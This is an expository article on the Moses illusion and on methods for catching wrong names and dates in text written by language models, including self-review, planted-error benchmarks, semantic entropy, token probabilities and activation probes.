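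In another Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, some participants memorised pairs before the test that linked each wrong name to something in the sentence where it would later appear. This raised the share of errors they accepted from 30% to 44% for closely related names and from 17% to 32% for less related ones. Anyone who has often read about Wilkins and DNA together has had similar practice.

### Why people accept Moses

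Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested four explanations, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) summarised in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. One was that people notice the error and politely ignore it. But participants were faster and more accurate when told to answer the gist of a question than when told to look for errors, so they were not taking an extra step to ignore the error. Another was that people skip over the name, but when participants read word by word, they spent no less time on the wrong names they missed than on those they caught. A third was that people fail to recall the right fact. Studying the facts beforehand made participants answer faster and more accurately but did not help them catch more errors.

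The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares the sentence with what is in memory and accepts it if enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, and the animals and the Ark match exactly, so the reader accepts the sentence. The reader rejects Nixon because he fits too badly. This is usually a sensible way to read, since people seldom phrase a fact exactly as the reader first learned it, but it lets through the kind of error that language models make.

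Drawing attention to the name helps less than it seems to. Kamas and colleagues had each student study some facts with the name in capitals ("NOAH") and others with the answer in capitals ("TWO"). Students missed 24% of the errors when the name had been in capitals and 33% when the answer had, but capitals on the name also made them reject more sound questions. Their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones, on a measure closely related to AUC, was 0.90 with the name in capitals and 0.87 with the answer, which was not a significant difference. Capitals on the name mainly lowered the threshold at which students called a question faulty. In a later experiment, capitals in the question itself did improve detection, though part of that gain also came from a lower threshold.

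### How often readers catch the error

The illusion is as strong as ever in recent experiments. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, each with "can't say" as an option. The students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions (their recall) and 11% of the sound ones (their false positive rate). In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

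More time helps somewhat. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had 100 Americans answer each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then let them answer again with no time limit. They answered 20.4% of the faulty questions correctly at first and 35.9% the second time. For sound questions the figures were 89.1% and 92.0%, so lack of knowledge explains little of the gap. People who were fooled were less confident in those answers than in their answers to sound questions. So a slight doubt about a name is worth checking, even when the reader can't say what is wrong.

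A wrong name may be harder to notice in text that is easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either a clear or a hard-to-read font. With the clear font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", missing the wrong name, compared with 8 of 15 with the hard-to-read font. But the hard-to-read font also reduced correct answers to a question about Switzerland that contained no error, from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. The samples were small and the experiment changed the font, not the prose, so it only suggests that a model's smooth style could hide its errors.

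Knowing the subject well helps readers catch a wrong name. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, point out that readers often fail to notice the error when a text calls the Atlantic the largest ocean. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach, Cantor and Marsh's experiments showed that expertise reduces such oversights.

In the experiment closest to proofreading, which Büttner also describes, Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short factual paragraphs. Readers found 80% of the errors in main clauses but only 69% of those in subordinate clauses, such as "rats" instead of "leeches" in "Bloodletting, generally accomplished with the aid of rats". Readers apparently treat such details as background and check them less. Model-written articles often put dates, titles and affiliations in subordinate clauses.

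These rates don't apply directly to text written by a language model. Büttner found that trick sentences differ from ordinary prose in several ways, and the participants in most of these experiments had been told to expect errors. They also usually knew the right answer, while someone reading about an obscure scientist usually doesn't. Partial matching can't reveal an error if the reader remembers nothing that contradicts it.

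Readers who miss an error can also go on to repeat it, even if they knew the correct fact. A researcher writing in The Conversation describes experiments in which people read stories containing false facts, such as that Saturn is the largest planet. Afterwards they were more likely to answer questions with those false facts, even if they had answered correctly two weeks before.

### Language models and trick questions

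Early chatbots could make the same mistake. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Vicuna, a small open model, questions of this kind, repeating each question 1,000 times. In one question, they called Snoopy, the dog in Charles Schulz's comic strip, either a cat or a mouse. ChatGPT flagged fewer errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one, as people do, but Vicuna did not show this pattern. Both models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models miss such errors.

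*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) tested 19 open models with words that don't fit at all. The models answered simple factual questions, and each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe" or "scarf". The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli repeated this with 100 questions and 101 replacements, and measured how predictable the next eight tokens were after each swap.

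The tokens became less predictable in all 19 models. Their surprisal, the negative log probability of a token, rose by an average of 0.06 to 0.54, equivalent to a 6% to 72% rise in perplexity. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. But only 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place, and fewer than one in a thousand said that a word had been substituted. The model with the largest rise in surprisal remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies. Such remarks often attributed the word to a typo, a joke by the model or the user's question. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" before correcting the name to Canberra.

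Models often fail to flag the word "scarf" in the middle of their own sentence, and a wrong name that fits is much less disruptive, so nobody should count on them to flag "Wilkins" as they write. However, the test didn't include the largest commercial models, and it measured what models do while writing, not how they proofread a finished text.

### What careful reading does catch

A careful reader can still find errors that conflict with something else in the text or with general knowledge. Suppose the DNA passage added that Watson was born in April 1928 and was 34 when he received the prize. He would have been 35 in December 1963, so the birth date, the age or the prize date must be wrong. The reader can't tell which from the subtraction, but knows what to look up. Names can also conflict, for example if a later paragraph refers to "Watson and Crick's model".

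Some dates are impossible on their own, such as 31 April, and others are impossible in context, such as when a prize is dated before the discovery it honours. Errors of scale stand out in a similar way. Few readers would accept that a village has three million inhabitants, but most would accept 3,400 when the correct figure is 3,100.

Catching a wrong name takes a different kind of reading from following the argument. In another of Kamas and colleagues' experiments, students who only had to look for faulty questions identified 62% of them, against 40% for students who also had to answer the questions, although some of that difference may again come from a lower threshold for calling a question faulty. Detection also rose from 47% after an irrelevant question to 59% after one that drew attention to what distinguishes the right name from the wrong one. A proofreader can do something similar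 by going through the names and dates separately, listing each person's dates and roles, and asking who else each name could have been.

Even this would not show whether the two sentences in the DNA example are correct. The prize comes a plausible ten years after the paper, and Watson and Wilkins did share it. A reader who asks who else could have written the paper may think of Crick, but has to look outside the text to find out whether he did.

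## Asking a language model to proofread without sources

A language model can proofread a finished text without web search or a source document, using only the text and its stored knowledge. A user asks it to list every name, date and number that seems wrong, and it often suggests corrections too. The model has stored far more facts than any one reader, so it can flag a wrong name that the reader would accept.

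The reviewer can be the model that wrote the text, in the same conversation or a new one, or a second model. A strong reviewer would probably flag both errors in the DNA example because so many texts pair Watson with Crick and give the year of their prize, but most names that need checking are much less famous.

### How a reviewer can miss the writer's error

If a model wrote 1963 because it never learned the year of the prize, it will still lack the year when it reviews the sentence. A second model may do no better, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A fact that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in another's too. If one model mistakenly writes a common fact in place of a rarer one, another will probably make the same mistake.

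The draft also influences the review, because a model predicts its verdict from all the text before it, including the wrong name. If the draft names "James Watson and Maurice Wilkins" and then mentions a prize that the two men did share, the model gives Wilkins a higher probability than it would have without the draft.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. He gave 14 open models the same error in two places, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The models often corrected the user's error but left the identical one in their own answer. Tsui measures this gap as

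> blind spot = 1 − (success rate after the model's own error) / (success rate after the user's error)

A model recovers from an error if it still reaches the right final answer. The average blind spot was 64.5%, so a model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors would recover from only about 21% of its own.

The errors were planted, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics, and the 14 models did not reason before answering. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so the result applies less to the strongest current models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

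The gain was much smaller for errors that models had made on their own in mathematics and factual answers. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Pasting a text into a new conversation as if someone else had written it is therefore sensible, but most of the errors will probably remain.

### Proofreading a newspaper

In the Nikkei study, Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 of the newspaper's corrections from 2020 to 2023 by type. They then planted seven of these types of error in other articles and asked models to find them. The table gives the number of real corrections of each type. The last column is the F1 score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on errors planted in Japanese Wikinews articles.

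| Type of error | Example | Real corrections | F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | Washington State for Oregon State | 57 | 43.7% |
| Whole phrase | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticized KPMG" | 30 | not tested |
| Number | 30 million yen for 35 million | 29 | 37.3% |
| Date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 | 34.0% |
| Wrong character, same sound | two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 | 40.8% |
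| Synonym | sales for operating profit | 18 | not tested |
| Number of digits | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 15 | 70.2% |
| Antonym | employment for unemployment | 14 | 41.2% |
| Unit or period | per barrel for per gallon | 11 | 57.1% |
| Other word | "proposed" for "plans to propose" | 9 | not tested |
| Grammar | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" | 4 | not tested |

To plant a wrong name, the researchers deleted a person, organisation, job title, place or country from an article and had a small language model fill the gap. They kept a replacement only if it was of the same kind as the original, and used another model to filter out synonyms. For dates, they changed the day, month or year, moving the year by no more than five. In one article, they changed the year Apple presented the first iPhone from 2007 to 2004. They replaced every occurrence of the word so that the article wouldn't contradict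 itself.

The main test used Nikkei articles from December 2020. Of these, 500 contained a wrong named entity, 600 contained an error of another type, and 100 were unchanged. GPT-5.4 received six worked examples and tagged the words it classified as wrong. Its precision was 78.7% and its recall 38.8%, for an F1 of 52.0%. About four in five of its flags were correct, but it missed about three in five of the wrong words.

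A check with 52% precision and 52% recall would have the same F1 but would raise more false alarms and miss fewer errors. GPT-5.4's flags were usually worth following up, but the absence of a flag was little evidence that the text was correct. Its precision would probably be lower on typical text, because eleven of the twelve articles tested had been altered, and precision falls when errors are rarer.

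Two smaller models, each with about 8 billion parameters, found only 6.2% and 8.6% of the wrong words. Training them on planted errors of the same types raised these shares to 28.7% and 21.1%, still well below GPT-5.4's.

Iwamoto and colleagues also graded the planted errors by what a reader needs to detect them:

- **The wording alone.** An article gives results for the period "from April to April".
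- **The surrounding text.** A chain's shops "decreased" from 306 to 693.
- **Knowledge of the world.** Donald Trump's private banker becomes Barack Obama's.
- **More than general knowledge.** A comparison between the EU and the United States gives 31% instead of 24%.

Most of the planted errors could be caught only with outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 was much worse at catching these than errors that conflicted with the surrounding text. It did fairly well on wrong units and wrong numbers of digits even when catching them took outside knowledge, probably because such errors are so large. For example, a reader can doubt that the heaviest person ever weighed 635 grams without knowing the actual record.

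GPT-5.4 did far worse on real errors. When the researchers ran the same test on the original text for 147 of the corrections that could be made by rewording, F1 fell to 16.9%. The researchers suggest that detecting real errors depends more on background knowledge that the text doesn't state. Many real corrections also concern facts that few texts mention, such as a department manager's name or a small company's capital. The real errors had also survived Nikkei's own editing, which would have removed the easier ones.

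All the articles were in Japanese and the real errors were made by people, so the figures don't transfer directly to English text written by a model. Only one of the 620 wrong answers the researchers examined from two collections of model errors involved a wrong character with the same sound, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit. GPT-5.4 found two of these three types most easily. Model errors often replaced one entity with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, and GPT-5.4 found such errors less easily. The researchers deliberately gave the models no way to look anything up, so the results don't apply to a reviewer with web search.

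### Short answers and long ones

The amount of text matters too. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, review their own answers. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether one sentence from it contained a hallucination, yes or no. Half of the sentences they used contained only supported entities, and half only unsupported ones.

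The AUC (0.5 is guessing) was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short answers to trivia questions, and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers full of names and dates. The larger model did better than the smaller one, but further training on this task helped only slightly. Probes, which read a model's internal activations instead of asking it, did better on the same sentences.

The gap between short and long text is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. For the trivia test, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly either all five times or never, which removed the borderline cases. For the long answers, another model with web search judged which entities were correct. In a test, it missed about one in five planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities, so some of the apparent mistakes in self-evaluation may be mistakes by the checking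 model. But long text is also harder to check, because one sentence can contain several facts and depend on the sentences before it.

### Finding the swapped word

A reviewer can suspect that a passage is wrong and still blame the wrong word. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) had a model alter answers from a well-moderated science forum on Reddit. In 474 answers, it swapped a term for a related one, for example "your RNA" for "your DNA". Human annotators kept only altered answers that were coherent and false.

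GPT-4o located 47% of the swapped terms, Gemma 3 27B 46%, and Llama 3.3 70B 13%. These models are now old, and the swaps mostly involved scientific terms rather than names or dates. Across all the models and both kinds of alteration in the test, 61% of the wrong guesses pointed to words unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step did not generally help the models judge whether an answer was false.

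In another task, Wang and colleagues marked the swapped term and asked for the original, which GPT-4o restored in 28% of cases. Exact-match scoring may have rejected some acceptable answers, but a reviewer that correctly flags a word can still suggest a wrong replacement.

### Why other tests give much better results

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, found that entity errors were the easiest kind to detect. In English answers, GPT-4o scored 96.1% on entity errors, 86.7% on wrong relations between entities and 74.4% on unsupported statements. Entity errors were also the easiest to detect in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and in summaries of dialogues.

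But in this test the model saw the correct original next to the altered version, and only had to name the type of error. It didn't have to know which name was right or decide whether there was an error. GPT-4o had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. The result is good evidence that models can spot a changed name when they have the correct text to compare it with, but little evidence of how well they proofread without it.

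*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the pessimistic results. The researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's model o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four versions of each answer, each with one planted error. One version replaced a key entity, such as a person, place, number or software library, with a related one. The researchers then asked two models to improve the altered answers without telling them that there was an error. A third model, which knew the right correction, judged whether they had fixed it, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

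Gemini 3 Flash fixed 85.1% of the swapped entities, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fixed 47.4%. When a simulated user told them what to correct, they fixed 94.8% and 83.1%. So a good model can repair most substitutions of this kind without being told what to correct or seeing a correct version.

Much of the gap is probably because these errors are easier to detect without sources than a wrong name in a biography. A model can often solve a programming or mathematics problem again and compare the results. The rest of the answer may also reveal the error. In one of the researchers' examples, an instruction to import the software library pandas became an instruction to import numpy, but the sentence still mentioned a "dataframe", which belongs to pandas. In the Nikkei articles, the researchers had replaced every occurrence of the name, and no calculation could recover the original.

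How well known a fact is also matters. Very many programs import pandas, while a company's capital may appear in only one article. No study has separately varied fame, obviousness and the material available to the reviewer, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But together they can explain scores as far apart as 96% and 17% without the studies contradicting each other.

### Choosing a second model

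A second reviewer adds less when it lacks the same facts as the first, because both miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each found 39% of the errors would together find about 63% if they missed errors independently, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence that such failures go together. They selected cases in which a model fixed the planted error only after the user explained it, then asked a reviewer model to choose the better of two revisions, one that fixed the error and one that left it in. For 205 errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix on its own, that model picked the corrected revision 54.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, picked it 54.6% of the time. For 574 errors that Qwen3-8B could not fix on its own, Qwen picked the corrected revision 67.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.8%.

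A much stronger reviewer therefore helped, but a slightly stronger related model did not. These figures cover all four types of error, and the reviewers may also have preferred some revisions for their style. Given only o3's original answer and the version with a swapped entity, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original 99.4% of the time. Older models did worse at such comparisons on scientific facts. In ReFACT, GPT-4o identified the altered answer in only 60% of pairs. The evidence supports using the strongest model available, but it doesn't show whether a model from another company would miss different names.

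### Questions answered away from the draft

Chain-of-verification, a method from 2023, is meant to remove the draft's influence. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the model plans questions to check its draft, answers them independently, and then revises the draft. For the DNA example, the questions could be "Who proposed the double-helix model of DNA in Nature in April 1953?" and "In what year did James Watson receive a Nobel Prize?" The model answers each one without seeing the two sentences. If it answers "Watson and Crick" and "1962", its answers reveal both errors.

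The question should leave out the name or date it is meant to check, because a question like "Did Watson and Wilkins propose the double helix?" would show the model the wrong name again.

Asking a model to proofread without sources works best when it has stored the right answer and wrote the wrong one by chance. With the invented probabilities from earlier, a model that wrote "Maurice" would write "Francis" nine times out of ten if it started again. Asking the question several times also gives a measure of the model's uncertainty. But a model that has stored the wrong name will give it again, and its agreement with the draft will look like confirmation.

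Whether models can correct themselves without outside help remains disputed. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which a model's feedback on its own output improved results on some tasks, but also work in which models generally failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Correction worked best with reliable outside information.

Newer variants of the method approach this problem differently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers the verification questions from retrieved documents and searches for more when its confidence is low, which makes the method a search with sources. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models of 2 to 12 billion parameters to verify their own answers from stored knowledge. But it trains and tests them on short trivia questions, the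 setting in which self-evaluation already worked best for the Llama models. Success there would not show that the method can find one wrong date in a long biography.

### When a proofreading pass is worth running

A proofreading pass takes little time, so it is worth running before slower checks. It is most useful for catching contradictions within the text, errors of scale and wrong details about famous subjects. It helps least with obscure people and exact dates, which are among the details a model is most likely to get wrong.

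Proofreading can work better if the reviewer is the strongest model available, preferably much stronger than the one that wrote the text, and sees the text in a new conversation. Asking for a list of suspect names and dates is better than asking for a corrected version, because a rewrite can change names that were right. For the details that matter most, it makes sense to also ask separate questions that leave out the name or date.

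Someone still has to look up every flag and suggested correction, and a text without flags needs the same checks as before. At GPT-5.4's recall on the planted Nikkei errors, a text with ten wrong words would still contain about six after the pass. Recall could well be lower on errors that an editor has already missed. If someone is going to look up every name and date anyway, the pass mainly helps them decide where to start.

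## Using a model's uncertainty and internal states as a warning

A model can write a name without any sign of doubt even when it gave another name almost the same probability. This uncertainty may show in its answers when the question is repeated, in its token probabilities or in its internal activations. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question several times, but only open models and some commercial services provide token probabilities, and reading activations requires the model's weights. These checks don't compare the name with a source, so they can give a reason to suspect it but can't prove it wrong.

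### Asking the same question again

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers to a question spread over different meanings. To check "Maurice Wilkins" in the DNA example, a user would:

1. Write a question that leaves the name out, such as "Who proposed the double-helix model of DNA with James Watson?"
2. Ask it ten times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Crick" and "It was Francis Crick" count as the same answer. Another model can do this when there are many questions.
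4. Calculate the entropy from the share of answers in each group.

If the shares are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub>,

> semantic entropy = −(p<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>K</sub> ln p<sub>K</sub>)

Suppose six answers name Crick and four name Wilkins. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367, or about 0.67. Other splits give these values:

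| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Six and four | 0.67 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Entropy can be as low for a consistent error as for a well-known fact. If all ten answers name Wilkins, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten named Crick.

The entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is in the draft. If nine answers name Crick and one names Wilkins, the entropy is only 0.33, which suggests that the model is fairly sure, even if the draft names Wilkins. It helps to compare the draft with the largest group of answers as well, because this catches a wrong name that the model sampled by chance.

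The main drawback is the number of answers the model must generate. A page with 40 names and dates needs 40 questions and 400 answers, which must then be grouped. The method can't score the words of a finished text directly, so Yeh and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Obeso and colleagues describe a version that takes less computation but is somewhat less accurate. It trains a classifier to predict the semantic entropy from the model's activations.

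Current chatbots still change their answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). Its staff annotated the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. Google DeepMind has tested whether models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

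Neither test measures how often names or dates change. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. If a chatbot gives the same outdated date every day, repeating the question won't expose the error. When the answer changes overnight, the cause may be an update to the model or a new search result rather than uncertainty.

### Token probabilities

A program with access to token probabilities can score a text without asking any questions. The simplest score for a token is its surprisal, −ln p. With the invented probabilities from earlier, "Francis" scores 0.11 and the wrong name, "Maurice", scores 3.00.

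But "Wilkins" scores almost 0. Yeh and colleagues average over the span, which halves the score of "Maurice Wilkins" to about 1.5, and a longer name would lower the average further.

Another score is the entropy of the whole distribution at that position:

> entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that the model could have written. This score is the same whether the model goes on to write "Francis" or "Maurice", so it can show that a position is risky but not that the model wrote the less likely name.

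Yeh and colleagues tested both scores on HalluEntity, their collection of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with 18,785 labelled entities. They had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they ran the biographies through 17 open models and used those models' probabilities instead. A checker can do the same with text from any closed model.

With Llama 3 8B as the scoring model, token entropy and surprisal both had a low AUC of 0.57. At its best setting, token entropy found 86% of the errors, but only 17% of its flags were correct, compared with 15% if every entity had been flagged.

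One reason for the false alarms is that a token can be improbable even when the model is not uncertain about the facts. "Watson was born in" can continue with "Chicago" or "1928", and because both are correct, they split the probability. A score called claim-conditioned probability is meant to correct for this by counting only alternatives that agree with the chosen word or contradict it. Its AUC was also 0.57, and at its best setting it flagged everything.

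How well surprisal detects errors also depends on position in the sentence. In the biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. But the models gave lower probabilities to the opening words, when many continuations were still possible, and higher ones later. Surprisal therefore raised more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more errors at the end.

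The best of the five scores, called Focus, addresses some of these problems. It scores only names and other keywords, and adjusts each probability for how common the word is. It then adds to each word's suspicion score part of the scores of the earlier words that the model's attention heads draw on. If a sentence in a footballer's biography gives the wrong club, a detail about that club later in the sentence becomes suspect too.

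This raised the AUC to 0.78. But Focus also flagged correct names, such as the film title *A Bronx Tale*, because the probabilities it starts from don't separate right names from wrong ones well. In the biographies with the fewest errors, all five scores had an F1 of only about 0.2. A larger scoring model usually improved results by less than 0.01.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors a model computes for each token. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to recognise wrong entities in long answers. Their simplest one, a linear probe, takes the vector from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and calculates

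> p<sub>i</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>i</sub> + b)

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the vector at token i, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Both w and b are learned during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a wrong entity.

The score of a span is the highest score of any token in it. Suppose w · h + b is 1 for "Maurice" and −2 for "Wilkins". The token scores are 0.73 and 0.12, so the span scores 0.73. Averaging them would give 0.43, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss the span. Taking the highest score suits names and dates because the error is often in a single token. For example, only the "02" in "born in 2002" may be wrong.

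During training, the probe first learns to give every token in a wrong span a high score. Later, only the highest-scoring token in each span counts, so the probe can concentrate on the part that reveals the error. The training data consisted of about 25,000 answers written by five open models and labelled by another model using web search.

A stronger version adds adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Training adjusts them together with the probe so that the activations carry more information about errors. Unlike a linear probe alone, adapters can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes kept the output of Llama-3.1-8B close to the original, and the AUC was still 0.89.

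The table compares these methods on text by Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is measured at the threshold where the method wrongly flags 10% of correct entities.

| Method | AUC, long text | Recall, long text | AUC, trivia answers | Recall, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
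| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

On long text, even the linear probe clearly beats the other signals. It adds almost no computation because it runs while the model writes. The results were much the same on medical answers, a subject the probes had not been trained on.

The best probe misses more than a quarter of the errors. In a text with 1,000 entities, 150 of them wrong, it would find 108 of the errors and flag 85 correct entities by mistake, so 56% of its flags would be correct. If only 20 of the entities were wrong, it would find about 14 of them and flag 98 correct ones by mistake, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

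These figures also measure agreement with the searching model's labels, which contain errors. Scoring against a model's labels is common in this research. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores its detector against labels from strong models such as GPT-5.

Obeso and colleagues aimed their probe at made-up names, dates and citations, which is a more serious limitation for this subject. They warn that many factual errors connect real entities in the wrong way, and that such a sentence may contain no single false entity for the probe to detect. "Maurice Wilkins" is an error of this kind. Their labels include some substitutions, but they don't report recall separately for substitutions and inventions, so recall on a name like Wilkins could be well below 72%.

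### Why short answers are easier

The probes' advantage shrinks on short answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap in AUC between the probe with adapters and the best other signal falls from 0.19 on long text to 0.14 on trivia. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 0.13 to 0.03, and token entropy beats the linear probe.

Obeso and colleagues don't test why, but it may be because a trivia question determines what the answer has to be about, so a low probability usually means doubt about the fact. In a long answer, it can also mean that the model could have mentioned something else. Leaving out the borderline trivia questions probably also helped, because questions the model always gets right tend to produce both high token probabilities and identical answers.

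Good results on short answers don't guarantee good results on an article. Linear probes trained only on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Probes trained on long text and tested on trivia lost less than 0.05 compared with probes trained on trivia.

### Probing another model's text

Someone checking text from a closed model can't read the activations that produced it, but can run the text through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, using each model's probe on text written by the others. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model.

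They conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that models share. This makes sense if a probe responds to how well a name agrees with what is stored in the model reading the text, since different models store many of the same facts. The probes also detected some wrong answers in mathematics, though they were trained mainly on entities.

Larger models were better detectors, and their text was harder to check. A small model may not have stored a fact that a larger one gets right, in which case it can't tell that fact from an error. The study included no large commercial models, so a probe on a small open model could do considerably worse on their text than these figures suggest.

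### Stopping the model before it answers

Because a probe works while the model writes, a program can stop the answer as soon as the probe scores one token too high, and reply "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tested this selective answering with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right.

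A stricter threshold raised the share of correct answers among those that remained, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. A model that would have answered at most 24 of 100 questions correctly would now answer about 12 correctly. The researchers consider this impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy. False alarms do less harm in proofreading, where an editor can check a flagged name in a few minutes and keep it if it is correct.

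### Later probes

Later researchers have tried more complex probes. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network. On long answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

Even the gain in AUC is doubtful. Liang and Wang report the same values, to four decimal places, for AUC and accuracy, which are different measures. Their perplexity and entropy scores also do no better than guessing on long text and much worse than guessing on trivia, where Obeso and colleagues found such scores useful. Liang and Wang also score individual tokens instead of whole entities, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

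*Features as Rewards* (2026) deals with finding names in new text, where nobody has marked them as they have in labelled test data. It uses one probe to decide whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and another to judge the entity as a whole. Further probes grade the model's attempts to correct or retract what it wrote.

### Errors that survive rewording

All these signals work best when the model is unsure, and not every error comes from uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted wrong answers by what happens when the question is reworded. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions without giving them documents or web search. For each question, they prepared 30 paraphrases that added no hints, and combined them with different instructions and five sampling settings. They then sorted the wrong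 answers into three groups:

- **Recoverable errors**, where at least one variant produces the right answer. Kim and colleagues call these semantic illusions, after the Moses illusion.
- **Persistent errors**, where every variant produces a wrong answer and none expresses doubt. They call these confabulations.
- **Expressed doubt**, where no variant produces the right answer but at least one produces something like "I don't know".

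About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels, which agree well with the labels from all 30 (about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, corrected for chance). But "persistent" only means that none of the paraphrases tried so far has produced the right answer, and another one still could.

"Recoverable" can also sound more reassuring than it should. For the median recoverable question, Gemma was right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so a majority vote would usually confirm the error. If each paraphrase independently has a 15% chance of producing the right answer, three paraphrases will produce it at least once 39% of the time, and ten will do so 80% of the time.

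A model can answer a question wrongly every time and still give different answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so the semantic entropy of its answers is high. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not one where the model gives the same wrong answer each time, such as always naming Wilkins.

### What the detectors flag

Kim and colleagues then tested existing methods for detecting and correcting errors, including seven that use uncertainty. The table breaks down the wrong answers and shows how many the seven methods missed on average. For the second set of labels, one instruction also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

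| Wrong answers | Share, no invitation to express doubt | Missed | Share, with the invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Expressed doubt | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

Most persistent errors were replaced by expressions of doubt when the prompt allowed for uncertain answers. Allowing them takes little effort, so it is worth doing in any question about a name or date. The few persistent errors that remained were the hardest to detect, and the methods missed half of them.

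Suspicion scores were highest for expressed doubt, averaging 0.61 without the invitation, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable errors. The methods were therefore best at flagging questions on which the model could be brought to admit that it didn't know. A detector can earn a good overall score this way and still miss confident errors, which readers have no reason to check. Few published scores separate confident errors from expressed doubt. In an audit by Kim and colleagues, only 35% of papers on the subject defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

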